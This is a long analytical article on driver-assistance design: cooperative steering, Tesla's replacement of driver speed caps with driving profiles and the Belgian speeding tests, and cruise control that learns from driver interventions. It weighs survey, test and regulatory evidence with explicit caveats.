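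IIHS uses the term "cooperative steering" for automatic steering that stays on while the driver steers within her lane. Between August 2023 and March 2024, Mueller and colleagues surveyed 1,260 American vehicle owners about it, all of whom used Level 2 assistance at least sometimes. The sample included about 315 owners each of Tesla, General Motors, Ford, and Nissan or Infiniti vehicles.

At the time, Ford's BlueCruise and Nissan's ProPILOT Assist kept steering while the driver adjusted the car's position, but Tesla's Autopilot and GM's Super Cruise stopped steering. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) reports that Super Cruise could be slow to resume even after the driver had re-centred the car in its lane and let go of the wheel.

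The researchers showed owners a video of a driver moving gently from one side of the lane to the other, and asked how their own car would respond. Most owners in all four groups believed that the steering assistance would stay on, but most Tesla and GM owners were wrong. Everyone in the survey first had to identify where the car shows that it is helping to steer, so the mistake was not simply due to unfamiliarity with the display. Mueller and colleagues suggest that people may expect steering assistance to stay on because functions such as emergency braking do.

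The survey gives little support to the claim that a clean handover prevents mode confusion, an argument some researchers use to defend systems that switch off. If a Tesla owner steers round a pothole and then lets go because she believes the car is still steering, the handover has caused mode confusion.

Owners also watched three videos of a car like theirs driving on a motorway with the assistance on. In one, the road was empty. In the other two, the car passed a pickup truck whose trailer was touching the lane line, and in one of these the truck had just been weaving in and out of its lane. Owners of cooperative systems were 40% less likely than other owners to say they would keep both hands off the wheel while passing the steady truck, and 48% less likely when the truck had been weaving. There was no clear difference on the empty road. For all three videos, owners of cooperative systems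 were also 26% to 36% more likely to say they would steer to one side of the lane.

The 40% and 48% correspond to small absolute differences, because few owners in any group would have kept their hands off the wheel. For the steady truck, the shares were 8% for Tesla, 10% for GM, 7% for Ford and 4% for Nissan. After the weaving, they were 9%, 11%, 7% and 3%. The average for Tesla and GM was therefore three to four percentage points higher than for Ford and Nissan with the steady truck, and five points higher with the weaving one. The 40% is also imprecise, with a plausible range of 9% to 61%.

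Much of the difference comes from Nissan's owners, and each group includes only two makers, so something other than cooperative steering could explain it. For example, Ford and Nissan owners used their assistance on more of their trips. Mueller and colleagues accounted for how often people usually drove hands-free, but they could not separate the steering design from other differences between the brands. Mueller acknowledged that there "could be many reasons" for the difference, but she considers it plausible that drivers grow reluctant to steer if they have to restart the system each time.

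The survey therefore cannot show that cooperative steering makes people keep their hands on the wheel. It also relies on owners watching a video and saying what they would do, and they may behave differently on the road. If the steering design does affect behavior, it probably does so through habit, since most owners of the other systems did not know that theirs switched off.

IIHS had already started rating cars on this feature. In the test in its *Safeguards For Partial Driving Automation Test Protocol and Rating Guidelines* (2024), a driver steers gently until the wheels on one side are within 30 centimetres of the lane line, stays there for at least five seconds and lets go. IIHS repeats this three times and counts the worst result.

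| Rating | What the automatic steering does | Penalty points |
|---|---|---|
| Good | Stays on throughout, although it may push less hard while the driver steers | 0 |
| Acceptable | Pauses, returns within three seconds after she stops steering, and the car clearly signals the change | 3 |
| Marginal | Pauses and returns within three seconds, without a clear signal | 6 |
| Poor | Switches off until she restarts it | 10 |

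IIHS adds these points to the penalties from six other categories, such as driver monitoring. A car needs fewer than 10 points for a good overall rating, so a car rated "poor" for cooperative steering can't get one.

The test does not measure how long the driver's correction lasts. When she lets go, the car may hold its new position or return to the centre, and both earn a "good" rating. A driver who wants extra distance from ten lorries in a row may therefore have to push the wheel ten times, even in a car with the best rating.

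The descriptions of the four makers' systems date from 2024, and manufacturers can change this behaviour with a new model or an update. *Hands-free assisted driving megatest* (McNamara, 2026) more recently compared seven cars on a 37-mile route in Britain. *The BMW iX3 Beat Tesla And Volvo* (Boeriu, 2026) reports that the British Tesla Model Y disengaged 11 times in response to driver inputs. If all 11 happened on that route, the driver had to restart the assistance about every three miles. A British Tesla may not behave like an American one, but the result suggests that Tesla had not fully adopted cooperative steering by November 2026. Buyers of a GM, Ford or Nissan should check the current behaviour on a test drive.

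### BMW's Symbiotic Drive

BMW has made cooperation between driver and assistance a selling point of its new electric models. In *Smart, safe, symbiotic*, BMW Group claims that a driver can steer, brake or accelerate gently without switching off the assistance, and that the iX3 is the first car in the world with brakes that work this way.

BMW Group also claims in *Symbiotic Drive* that the car uses the driver's steering and the direction of her gaze to infer what she wants, adapts immediately, and takes over again after she has finished. In the torque model, adapting could mean reducing the gain, moving the target, or both, and BMW does not explain which. These documents also do not state how hard she can brake before the assistance ends, or how often the car infers her wishes incorrectly.

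The cooperative brake suits a driver who wants to leave a gap for a car joining from a side road, but not one who finds 120 km/h too fast, because the car returns to its earlier speed afterwards.

BMW uses the same signals in lane keeping. BMW Group's *When do active safety intervene* (2026) explains that the function does not intervene if an indicator, active steering or a look over the shoulder shows that the driver means to leave the lane, unless the car predicts a risk. If this works, a driver passing parked cars should no longer have to steer against the assistance as the Hyundai owner in Manchester did.

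Gaze is less reliable as consent. In the iX3, a glance into the mirror confirms a lane change, but the driver also uses that glance to decide whether she wants one. She might see a fast motorcyclist some way back and prefer to wait, although the car classifies the gap as large enough. By then, her glance may already have confirmed the manoeuvre. A separate action, such as pressing the indicator after looking, would be slower but would clearly express her decision.

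Most of the evidence for these functions comes from BMW. The company reports that in July 2026, steering and braking interventions helped prevent a potential collision in 243,977 cases across its European fleet. Those cars had the previous generation of assistance, so the figure does not measure Symbiotic Drive's performance. It also depends on BMW's judgement of what would have happened without the interventions. BMW cites the iX3's five stars from Euro NCAP as independent confirmation of its approach. The rating is independent, but it covers the whole car, including crash protection, and is not proof that the software reads a driver's gaze correctly.

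Auto Express' *BMW's new ADAS tech* describes a journalist's drive in an iX3 prototype. Gentle braking did not cancel cruise control, and the car changed lanes after he looked in the mirror. It also let him cross the lane line to avoid a stranded car. He drove on BMW's test track with the company's vice president for automated driving beside him. The drive therefore confirms that the functions exist, but not that they work in ordinary traffic.

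The British comparison is better evidence because journalists drove the iX3 and its rivals on the same public roads. Boeriu, who writes for a BMW enthusiast site, reports that the iX3 came first, with 18 out of 20 points for assisted driving. But that score combines cooperative steering and braking with the rest of the assistance.

Top Gear's *Long-term review*, a longer test, was less favorable. The tester found the iX3's "Route and junction assistant" so intrusive that passengers thought he had lost the ability to drive. Switching off lane keeping and several other functions did not help. Once he switched off the junction assistant, he felt mostly in control of the car again, and the setting stayed off on later trips. This is one person's experience with one function, but it shows that a driver may still need an off switch in a car that its maker designed for cooperation.

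### Conflict, responsibility and over-reliance

Shared control can cause a crash when the driver steers around one side of an obstacle and the system steers around the other. Suppose the gain is again 0.5 newton-metres per degree, the system's target is six degrees to the right, and the driver wants to steer six degrees to the left. If she applies 3 newton-metres, her torque cancels the motor's when the wheel is straight, and the car hits an obstacle that either the driver or the system could have avoided alone. To reach her own angle, she would need to apply 6 newton-metres.

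Conflict is also a nuisance in ordinary driving. Mueller and colleagues mention complaints about systems that stay on but resist so strongly that drivers feel they are fighting the car. IIHS could still rate such a system "good" for cooperative steering, because its test checks only whether the assistance stays on.

The Delft experiment found no detectable difference in conflict between the two kinds of control, even though traded control lets only the driver or the car steer at a time. Participants complained about forces against their intentions under both. It may be better to reduce the motor's torque quickly once the driver is clearly steering on purpose. The driver in the example would then need much less than 6 newton-metres to reach the angle she wants.

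Under UNECE's Level 2 rules, the driver remains responsible even when the system is also turning the wheel, despite the worry that shared steering makes it impossible to tell who is responsible. Participants in the Delft experiment felt highly responsible under both shared and traded control, with no significant difference between the two. One participant felt less responsible under shared control when the wheel seemed to force a movement, and another felt less responsible under traded control when not actively steering.

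These ratings show only that people accept responsibility when told they have it, as the researchers had told participants before the experiment. George and colleagues find this troubling, because drivers may accept blame for crashes that the system left them unable to prevent. Carmakers could make responsibility easier to determine by recording the driver's torque and the motor's torque separately. If a car hit a barrier, the record would show whether the driver was steering away from it while the motor steered towards it.

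Over-reliance is harder to rule out. If light steering doesn't switch assistance off, a driver may rest her hands on the wheel and let the motor steer. The faster reactions in the Delft experiment suggest that shared control can keep drivers alert. But participants also tended to trust the car more and feel safer under shared control, and after months of use, that trust might make them less attentive. Each participant drove for only about 14 minutes in the main experiment, which is far too short to show whether this happens.

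The IIHS survey also gives reason to doubt that being able to steer along with the car makes people do it. Across the four groups of owners, 66% to 76% preferred to let the system handle the steering, and only 13% to 18% preferred to be involved. Ford owners' cars had cooperative steering and allowed hands-free driving on some roads, and 18% of these owners said they drove with both hands off the wheel all the time they used the system, the highest share of the four groups.

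Mueller and colleagues suggest that assistance could require drivers to take part in the steering regularly. They acknowledge that this is difficult on a straight motorway, where long stretches need little steering. Drivers might also learn to meet the requirement with as little effort as possible, as some Tesla owners did with the car's reminders to hold the wheel.

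## Speed caps and driving profiles chosen in advance

A driver who corrects her car's speed on every trip may prefer to choose its settings before she sets off. She could set a constraint, such as a top speed of 110 km/h, or a single preference, such as cruising at about 105 km/h, which the car weighs against other factors. Or she could pick a driving profile, which combines several preferences.

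These touchscreen settings differ most when the software misjudges the situation. In easy traffic, they may have much the same effect.

### Weights and limits

Planning software often calculates a cost for each action the car could take and chooses the action with the lowest cost. A very simple planner that chooses only a speed might use this formula:

cost = a × (speed − limit)² + b × (speed − flow)²

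Here the limit is the speed limit that the car has detected, and the flow is the speed that the software considers normal for that road and traffic. The weights a and b set how much each of them matters. The cost is lowest at the weighted average of the two:

chosen speed = (a × limit + b × flow) ÷ (a + b)

A driving profile changes the weights a and b. Suppose a is three times b in a calm profile, equal to b in a standard profile, and a third of b in a fast one. A cap of 65 km/h doesn't change the weights but excludes every speed above 65 km/h.

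| Situation | Calm | Standard | Fast | With a cap of 65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit 50, flow 60 | 52.5 | 55 | 57.5 | No change |
| Limit 50, flow 90 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 60 in calm, 65 in the others |
| Limit 50 misread as 80, flow 90 | 82.5 | 85 | 87.5 | 65 in all three |

A driver who mostly meets the first situation might think of the calm profile as "a little over 50". But when the car misreads the sign, that profile drives at 82.5 km/h, faster than the fast profile does in either of the other situations. The chosen speed depends on the limit and flow that the car detects, so no positive weights can keep it below 65 every time. Adding a preference for 55 wouldn't guarantee this either. With the same weight as the other two terms, it would lower the standard profile's speed in the last situation only from 85 to 75.

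A trained network doesn't have to contain a formula like this, but the distinction still applies. A profile influences the speed the network proposes. A few lines of ordinary code can then apply a cap by replacing any higher speed with 65. Tesla explains in the manual for cars with a maximum-speed setting that this setting limits the car's speed but does not determine it.

A cap can be a fixed speed, such as 65 km/h, or an offset, such as 15 km/h above the speed limit. An offset adapts to each road, but it relies on the car to read the limit correctly. If the car mistakes a 50 km/h zone for an 80 km/h zone, an offset of 15 km/h allows 95 km/h. A misread limit doesn't change a fixed cap, but the driver has to adjust the cap between town and motorway.

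### How Tesla removed the speed offset

Until October 2025, North American drivers using Full Self-Driving could choose how far above the speed limit the car might go, and adjust this offset with a scroll wheel on the steering wheel. Version 14 removed this option. According to the release notes reproduced in Ali's *Tesla FSD v14 comes with the laziest speed profile named 'Sloth'*, the car now sets its speed based on the driver's profile, the speed limit and the surrounding traffic. The scroll wheel now changes the profile instead of the offset.

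The first release had four profiles. Version 14.1.2 added a fifth, Mad Max, according to Teslarati's *Tesla exec hints at FSD Mad Max mode’s killer feature*. The table combines Tesla's American manual with the release notes.

| Profile | Speed | Lanes |
|---|---|---|
| Sloth | Below the speed limit | More conservative choice of lane than Chill |
| Chill | Higher than Sloth | Slower lanes, very few lane changes |
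| Standard | Normal, adjusted to the flow of traffic | No special behaviour listed |
| Hurry | Faster | More frequent lane changes |
| Mad Max | Faster than Hurry | More frequent lane changes than Hurry |

The manual lists other inputs the car uses, including navigation data and past data from other Teslas. Sloth is the default, and the car saves the driver's last choice.

Each profile controls both speed and lane choice, so a driver cannot change one without the other. If she finds Standard slightly too fast and switches to Chill, the car also moves to slower lanes. No profile suits someone who wants to cruise at 105 km/h but still overtake lorries promptly.

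According to the release notes, more assertive profiles have higher maximum speeds, so Tesla may still apply its own cap in each profile. The manual doesn't give the maximum speeds, and the driver cannot choose them.

Updates can also change what a profile does, whereas a cap of 65 mph would mean the same speed in every version. After version 14.2.1 in November 2025, a writer at Teslarati found that Hurry seemed to go no more than about 10 mph over the limit on motorways, and that switching to it from Mad Max made the car brake abruptly. Two months later, a writer for the site complained that Mad Max had driven at 32 mph in a 35 mph zone, although the traffic ahead had pulled well away.

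Reports differ on when the offset was removed. SlashGear's *Man Gets Busted For Speeding* dates the removal to July 2026. The release notes are better evidence, and the technology columnist Larry Magid had already found the offset missing from version 14.1.4. SlashGear's date is probably a mistake, unless it refers to cars that received version 14 late.

Tesla's engineers have defended the removal in brief posts on X. Magid's *Tesla's FSD no longer lets drivers set their own speed* quotes two by Phil Duan, a Tesla software engineer. In October 2024, Duan called set speed "a legacy concept from cruise control" and wrote that Full Self-Driving treats almost all user inputs as errors. After the removal, he wrote that maximum speed was still too complicated, so Tesla deleted it.

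On 3 August 2026, Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, posted, "Max speed control is an anti pattern." Programmers use "anti-pattern" to mean a common solution that looks helpful but makes things worse. He added that Tesla was working to better learn users' "implied preferences". Teslarati's *Tesla’s AI lead doubles down on FSD’s speed strategy* took this to mean that the control would not return. One Australian owner replied that incorrect speed zones were his main reason for disengaging the system.

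Some American owners report that a separate speed limit still works in Full Self-Driving. They can set it only while parked, and no lower than 50 mph (80 km/h), so it is of little use in town.

InsideEVs reports that European Teslas have a maximum speed and an offset instead of the American profiles, so drivers in Europe can set a cap that American drivers can't. European drivers can also turn on Contextual Max Speed, which lets the car adjust the maximum according to what its cameras see.

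### Two drivers stopped for speeding

Fred Lambert, the editor of the electric-car news site Electrek, was showing Tesla's Full Self-Driving to two passengers in Quebec when a police officer stopped him. Lambert writes in *Tesla ‘Full Self-Driving’ got me a speeding ticket* that he had turned the system on in the Standard profile less than two minutes earlier, and that it had sped up to 78 km/h in a 50 km/h zone.

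Before version 14, Lambert used to set an offset of 15 km/h. With that setting, the car would have stopped accelerating at about 65 km/h. He would still have been speeding, but he believes police in Quebec generally tolerate 10 to 20 km/h over the limit.

This is a single self-reported case from a critic of Tesla's decision. His dashcam video shows that Full Self-Driving was on and that he wasn't pressing the accelerator, but not which profile he had chosen. He accepts responsibility for the ticket, and he could have prevented it. A car accelerating at one metre per second squared takes almost eight seconds to go from 50 to 78 km/h, long enough for an attentive driver to brake. But he had guests in the car and, like any driver, could miss a gradual increase in speed, which a cap would have prevented without his attention.

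Lambert still uses Full Self-Driving on motorways, where he is comfortable with Standard's cruising speed of 111 km/h, but he has largely stopped using it on ordinary roads. Because the speed cap is missing, he goes without assistance that he would have liked to keep.

In August 2026, police in Parker, Colorado, stopped a Tesla doing 64 mph in a 45 mph zone. The driver denied driving and said Autopilot was on, according to TechRadar's *'I wasn’t driving. I had Autopilot on'*. The officer replied that this was not the first such driver he had stopped. The police published the video and said that a driver using assistance is still legally responsible for operating the car safely.

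The Colorado case is weaker evidence about profiles, because the driver's word is the only evidence that the software chose the speed, and nobody has reported which profile was on. It does show how a driver can misunderstand his responsibility, as he seems to have thought he wasn't responsible for the speed because the software had chosen it.

### Tesla's argument against a cap

The posts by Duan and Elluswamy suggest an argument with three premises. The right speed depends on the situation, the car can judge the situation, and it can learn what its driver likes. If all three are true, a cap is unnecessary, and setting one badly only makes the driving worse.

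The first premise is true. A speed that is fine on a dry, empty street may be far too fast in the rain beside a playground. But this is an argument against a fixed target speed, which Duan criticised in 2024, and not against a cap, since a car with a cap of 65 can still slow to 30 in the rain. The right speed also depends on things the car may have no information about, such as whether a passenger gets carsick or how much risk of a fine the driver will accept.

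The second premise is harder to defend. After checking that no children were about, Magid drove past a school during school hours in the Standard profile. The car passed at 30 mph while its screen showed a limit of 20. This was only one columnist's experience on a single drive. A researcher at the University of Queensland (2026) used Full Self-Driving for 100 days and found that it often drove with great precision but had trouble with limits that apply only at certain times, such as those in school zones.

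Johanna.be, a Belgian non-profit that campaigns for pedestrians and cyclists, ran the most systematic independent test. It drove a new Model 3 for about 400 km in and around Brussels between 20 and 22 July 2026. Auto.cz's *Letní test FSD v Belgii ukázal problémy s dodržováním rychlostního limitu* gives the fullest account of the method. The car ran version 14.2.2.6 in its standard mode, on dry roads. The testers had set the speed offset to 0% and switched off Contextual Max Speed, so they had not permitted the car to exceed the limit.

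For *Full Self Driving dans les zones à basse vitesse* (September 2026), Johanna.be drove through 29 stretches of road with a 30 km/h limit, some more than once, for a total of 59 passes. The car exceeded the limit on 16 of the 29 stretches (55%). The group gives an average speed of 44 km/h for those stretches. Auto.cz explains that this is the mean of the highest speeds the car reached, so the car did not drive at 44 km/h throughout. If a stretch began right at the sign, the peak could also have been high because the car was still braking from 50 km/h.

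The Tesla often detected the 30 km/h limit correctly and showed it briefly, then displayed 50 as the limit in force without passing another sign. It displayed a wrong limit on about 90% of the 30 km/h stretches. According to Autoblog.nl's *Tesla FSD rijdt continu te hard in België*, the sign recognition in a Citroën C3 showed the correct limit on all the same stretches, so the signs are unlikely to be the cause.

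This error also made the driver's cap ineffective. With an offset of 0%, the maximum speed equals the limit the car has registered. If that is 50, the car can drive at 44 and stay within its cap. The driver could still roll the maximum down to 30 by hand, but only if she noticed the sign and trusted it over the display.

On residential streets with a 20 km/h limit, the car drove too fast in 5 of 12 places, with peak speeds averaging about 26 km/h. It did not display the correct limit on any of the six cycle streets, where Belgian law forbids drivers to overtake cyclists, and it tried several times to overtake them. Still, Johanna.be found the car generally cautious and courteous towards pedestrians and cyclists, and it often gave way to them.

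An advocacy group obtained these results with one car and one software version, on roads it chose itself. Even if the 29 stretches were a random sample of Brussels' 30 km/h zones, the true share with errors could plausibly be anywhere from 38% to 72%. Still, the sample is large enough to show that errors were not rare on the roads the group tested.

Some evidence also supports Tesla. The Straits Times' *Tesla’s supervised self-driving system often misreads speed limits, Belgian safety group finds* (2026) mentions a Tesla study from September, which claims that cars with Full Self-Driving do not speed excessively and match the surrounding traffic. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, which first approved the system in Europe, made more than 1,000 test runs of its own, according to its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*. A system can pass most such tests and still misjudge low-speed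 streets, where errors matter most to pedestrians. Johanna.be cites a World Health Organization estimate that a pedestrian hit at 44 km/h is almost six times as likely to die as one hit at 30 km/h.

The third premise, about learning preferences, concerns software that Tesla was still developing in August 2026. Even if the software works, a learned preference acts like a weight in the simple planner, so it doesn't guarantee a maximum speed. The software also needs examples from the driver, and a driver in a borrowed car or on her first trip abroad has provided few. Tesla could offer a cap as well as learning preferences.

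### Driving slower than the traffic

A cap can itself be dangerous if it holds the car well below the speed of surrounding traffic. Suppose a driver caps her speed at 90 km/h for a snowy trip, forgets about it, and a week later joins a dry motorway where her lane is moving at 120. The cars behind gain on her at 30 km/h, or just over 8 metres per second. A driver who sees her from 100 metres away has 12 seconds to slow down or change lanes, but only three seconds if he doesn't look up until he is 25 metres away.

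Lambert accepts part of this point. He thinks nobody wants a car that does exactly 50 while everyone else does 60, and he used his offset to keep up. RDW gave a similar reason, safety and traffic flow, for the margin above the speed limit that it originally allowed in Europe.

Because driving much slower than traffic is dangerous, a cap should be easy to raise. The driver should be able to exceed it by pressing the accelerator, and the car could alert her when the cap is keeping her much slower than the traffic. It could also ask her at the start of a trip whether to keep a cap she set earlier. The danger would remain without a cap, because Tesla's default profile in America, Sloth, drives below the speed limit and will be slower than the traffic on many roads.

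Keeping up with traffic also doesn't explain the Belgian results. When no vehicle or red light held the car back, it exceeded the limit on 59% of clearly marked 30 km/h stretches, and its peak speeds averaged almost 46 km/h.

How to balance these risks on other roads is less clear. Tesla's *Article 39*, a page of evidence for EU approval, compares collision rates by road type. But Tesla acknowledges that its fleet-wide studies do not control for traffic density, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the situation, so they can't show whether a car that keeps up with traffic above the speed limit is safer than one whose driver has capped its speed.

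### Who chooses the speed and who pays the fine

Regulators have cited the driver's responsibility as a reason to accept the speeding. In Claims Journal's *Sweden May Oppose Tesla's Supervised Self-Driving Tech in Europe Over Speeding Concerns* (2026), an Estonian official said that speed remained a concern, but that Estonia had approved the system because the driver is ultimately responsible. Denmark's road authority also considers the driver fully responsible, and the Flemish transport ministry told Reuters the same.

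The American design violates the principle that a person should be responsible only for what she has authority over. Tesla decides what "Standard" means on a given road and can change it overnight, but the driver pays any speeding fine and may get penalty points.

Lambert's ticket was fair because the driver can brake, choose Sloth or drive herself, and the manual warns her to stay attentive. But braking ends the assistance, Sloth may be slower than she wants, and constantly watching the speedometer takes attention away from the road. A cap, which Tesla had already built, would let her meet her legal duty with almost none of these drawbacks.

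One owner suggested on X that Tesla should accept liability for speeding tickets instead. That would give the company a strong reason to get the speed right, but drivers would have less reason to supervise the system, and a manufacturer cannot easily take over penalty points. Restoring the cap seems simpler.

The case for letting a driver cap the car's speed is strongest when she sets the cap at or below the speed limit. An offset of 15 km/h above the limit also lets her instruct the car to break the law, and the people she might hit have had no say in that decision. Even if a driver has the right to go slower than the software would, it does not follow that she should be able to make the software speed.

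### Speed limits in European and UN rules

The 2024 text of UN Regulation 171 caps Level 2 assistance at the country's highest speed limit, and drivers cannot raise that cap. It is the same on every road, so it prevents extreme speeds on motorways but does not keep a car to the limit in a 30 zone.

How much further the rules go is disputed. ETSC, a safety campaign group, urged the European Commission and member states to reject two of Tesla's speed functions, presumably Speed Offset and Contextual Max Speed, in *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (2026). RDW had approved the system in April with an offset of up to 50% above the detected limit.

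Tesla applied for EU-wide approval under Article 39 of the EU's type-approval law, which covers new technology that does not fit the existing rules. A national authority can approve such a system provisionally, and other countries can recognise that approval before the member states vote. The Czech transport ministry was among those that initially wanted the speed functions clarified, citing one that could adapt the maximum speed to the surrounding traffic when the car could not reliably determine the limit. It later recognised the Dutch approval after receiving more technical documents and information on operating experience.

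On 3 November 2026, RDW announced that it had approved changes requested by Tesla (Afonso, 2026, *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*). The largest offset above the speed limit that a driver can choose fell from 50% to 10%, so the highest speed she can select in a 30 km/h zone dropped from 45 to 33 km/h. The offset also returns to 0% at every start, and the other speed functions are now off by default, according to UA.News' *Tesla limits speeding for driver-assistance system in Europe*. Tesla also renamed the system Tesla Assisted Driving. Germany had demanded the smaller offset and the new name in return for its support, according to the Romanian article *Tesla schimbă regulile pentru șoferii din Europa. Ce restricții apar*.

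The new rule reduces the driver's authority to go faster but still lets her choose a lower maximum. Resetting the offset also protects her if she forgets about it, much like the EU legal requirement that speed assistance switch back on at every start.

The member states may vote on 15 December 2026 (ETSC, *Q&A*, 2026). In early December, the European Commission confirmed that the system needs further safety changes before it can receive EU-wide approval (Jakobi, *Tesla Assisted Driving*, 2026).

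The November changes would not have prevented the speeding in Brussels, because the testers had already set the offset to 0% and switched off Contextual Max Speed. Both the old and the new offset are based on the speed limit the car identifies. If it misidentifies a 30 km/h zone as a 50 km/h zone, a driver who chooses the full 10% offset has a cap of 55 km/h.

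## Cars that learn from the driver's interventions

A driver may press the accelerator every time she overtakes because cruise control speeds up too slowly for her. Dozens of these interventions show that she wants faster acceleration, but an ordinary cruise control doesn't learn from them and will be just as slow when she overtakes the next lorry.

A car that learned from a driver's interventions would store each one with the traffic situation and use them to predict what she wants in similar situations. Engineers call such an example a training signal. This could spare her the repeated presses and the search for a setting. But the car records only the movements of her hands and feet, so the software has to infer her reasons.

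### Learning to overtake and to follow

Cruise control can learn from a driver's interventions. Xu and colleagues trained an experimental system on one driver's accelerator presses, using a method they call "context-driven personalized adaptive cruise control" (CoP-ACC).

The driver, who had commuted by motorway for eight years and had a dynamic driving style, made three round trips in a Renault Austral on a three-lane French motorway. On the first trip, cruise control managed the speed and the driver had to keep off the pedals. On the second, the driver drove without cruise control. On the third, cruise control was on, but the driver could press the accelerator whenever it was too slow.

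The researchers marked 223 overtakes in the recordings and used 140 of them, 88 from the manual trip and 52 in which the driver overrode cruise control. They left out the other 83, in which cruise control did all the accelerating, because they consider only the driver's own pedal use reliable evidence of what the driver wants.

For each of the 140 overtakes, they took the curve of the car's acceleration during the pass and 11 measurements from just before it, such as the car's speed, the distance to the vehicle ahead and how far the car was below its target speed. An algorithm sorted the curves by similarity into three groups, which amount to brisk, moderate and gentle acceleration. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, then learned to predict the group from the 11 measurements. Finally, a neural network learned how single overtakes differ from the average of their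 group:

predicted acceleration = average curve of the predicted group + learned correction

Xu and colleagues use groups because a model that predicts the curve directly tends to blend brisk and gentle examples into an intermediate acceleration, which the driver would probably override again.

| Group | Peak acceleration, as printed | Overtakes on the manual trip | Overtakes with an override |
|---|---|---|---|
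| Brisk | 0.15 m/s² | 19 | 29 |
| Moderate | 0.08 m/s² | 8 | 20 |
| Gentle | 0.01 m/s² | 61 | 3 |

The printed units can hardly be right. At 0.15 metres per second squared, a car would need more than a minute to get from 90 to 130 km/h, which is too slow to count as aggressive. If the figures are fractions of g, the acceleration due to gravity, the brisk peak is about 1.5 metres per second squared, which fits a quick overtake much better. The comparisons between the groups hold in either unit.

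The random forest picked the right group for 89% of the test data. The test set was a fifth of the 140 overtakes, so that means 25 out of 28. With so few cases, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 73% to 96%. Always guessing "gentle" would be right for 46% of all the overtakes. The neural network's correction reduced the average error by only about 5%, so most of the accuracy comes from sorting the overtakes into three groups.

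The prediction depended most on the car's speed and how far that was below the target speed. This driver mainly overrode cruise control when stuck close behind a slower vehicle. Measures of driving style, such as how smoothly the driver steered, hardly affected the prediction.

Most people might want to accelerate briskly in that position. Data from a single driver can't show whether the model has learned a personal preference or a general weakness of the cruise control, which Renault could fix for everyone by recalibrating it. The test overtakes also came from the same trips as the training data, so the result may not hold on other roads or in heavy traffic.

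Nobody has driven with the finished model either. The researchers gave it situations from the first trip, in which the driver had no say, and compared its curves with real overrides in similar situations. The model gained speed much as the driver did, but started earlier and peaked lower. It is unknown whether the driver would still have pressed the pedal if the model had been in control. Xu and colleagues have begun a simulator study of how people and the model affect each other.

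Other researchers have worked on following distance, which is simpler to learn than an acceleration curve. *Real-time Learning of Driving Gap Preference for Personalized Adaptive Cruise Control* (2023) uses inverse reinforcement learning. This method starts from a person's recorded driving and looks for a scoring rule under which that driving would have been the best choice. The software then uses the rule to derive a table of the driver's preferred distance at each speed.

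A driver might keep 35 metres behind the next car at 80 km/h and 60 metres at 110 km/h. Those gaps are about 1.6 and 2 seconds, so no single gap setting reproduces her habit, but a table of gaps at different speeds can. Xu and colleagues describe a method that uses such a table and adjusts the preferred gap when the driver overrides the system.

### What an override means

A car can learn from an override only as well as its software can guess why the driver acted.

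Suppose the software puts the probability that a driver wants lower speeds at 0.3. If she does, she will brake on a given stretch of road with a probability of 0.5, and if she doesn't, with a probability of 0.1. When she brakes, Bayes' rule gives the new probability:

(0.3 × 0.5) ÷ (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.68

Now suppose a child runs towards the road. Almost everyone brakes for a child, so the probability of braking is 0.9 whatever speed the driver prefers. The formula then gives 0.3 again, so the software correctly learns nothing about her preference.

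| What happens | Probability if she wants lower speeds | Probability if she doesn't | New probability that she wants lower speeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| She brakes on a clear road | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.68 |
| She brakes for a hazard | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.30 |
| She brakes, and there may or may not have been a hazard (even odds) | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.38 |
| She doesn't brake on a clear road | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.19 |

The software can distinguish braking for a hazard from braking for comfort only if the car detects the hazard. When a driver brakes for a stationary car that the system missed, the record is the same as when a driver brakes because the speed feels unpleasant. In both cases, the driver pressed the brake and the sensors detected nothing in the way. The software can therefore easily misclassify the interventions that matter most for safety as matters of taste.

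In that case the mistake makes the car slower, which may only annoy the driver. A mistake that makes it faster is worse. A driver who presses the accelerator because the car is braking for a shadow under a bridge wants it to stop braking for shadows. If the software treats this as a request for more speed, the car may go faster even on roads without shadows.

Repetition helps, but less when the events share a cause. A second braking on a clear road raises the probability from 0.68 to 0.91 if the two events are independent. Two brakings in the same shower are not independent, because the rain may have caused both. Tesla users told Nordhoff and De Winter that they took over to spare a nervous passenger or to avoid embarrassment, and such reasons can recur on every trip with the same passenger.

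The last row of the table covers the trips on which she does not brake. This is also evidence, and it lowers the probability from 0.3 to 0.19. CoP-ACC discards this kind of evidence when it leaves out the overtakes that the driver accepted, though the manual trip partly makes up for the loss. Without cruise control, 61 of the driver's 88 overtakes were gentle, compared with only 3 of the 52 overrides. Learning from overrides alone would suggest that this driver nearly always wants to accelerate hard.

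Not intervening is also ambiguous. Tessie's *Version 2026.20.10* (2026), a copy of Tesla's release notes from July, lists a display of the distance driven without an intervention and the driver's longest streak. A driver who is proud of a long streak has a reason to put up with a lane change she dislikes. If the car counts her restraint as approval, it learns a preference she doesn't have. The display also gives her a small incentive not to intervene when she should.

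The simplest remedy is to ask the driver why she intervened. The same Tesla release lets her select a reason on the main screen after taking over. From an answer such as "too fast" or "obstacle", the software could identify which row of the table applies. But the question appears just after she has taken control, when she should be looking at the road. A car could instead store the two or three interventions that were hardest to interpret and display questions about them once she has parked. Tesla's notes also describe the answers as help for improving Self-Driving in general, so they may not be used to learn the preferences of the driver who gives them.

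### Do people want a car that drives as they do?

Kia's adaptive cruise control learns only while the driver is driving the car herself. The design assumes that her own driving shows how she wants the car to drive.

In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018) tested the assumption with 15 students. In the first session, the students drove a simulated route with motorway and city sections. In a later session, they sat in a simulated automated car that drove parts of the route in four styles: aggressive, defensive, another participant's and their own. The researchers had changed the scenery and smoothed the recordings, and they did not tell the students that their own driving was among the four.

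On average, the students preferred a significantly more defensive style than their own. Nine of the 15 preferred a different style from their own on at least one of the four driving tasks. Yet on each task, between 80% and 93% preferred the style they believed was closest to theirs, although between 46% and 67% failed to identify their own driving.

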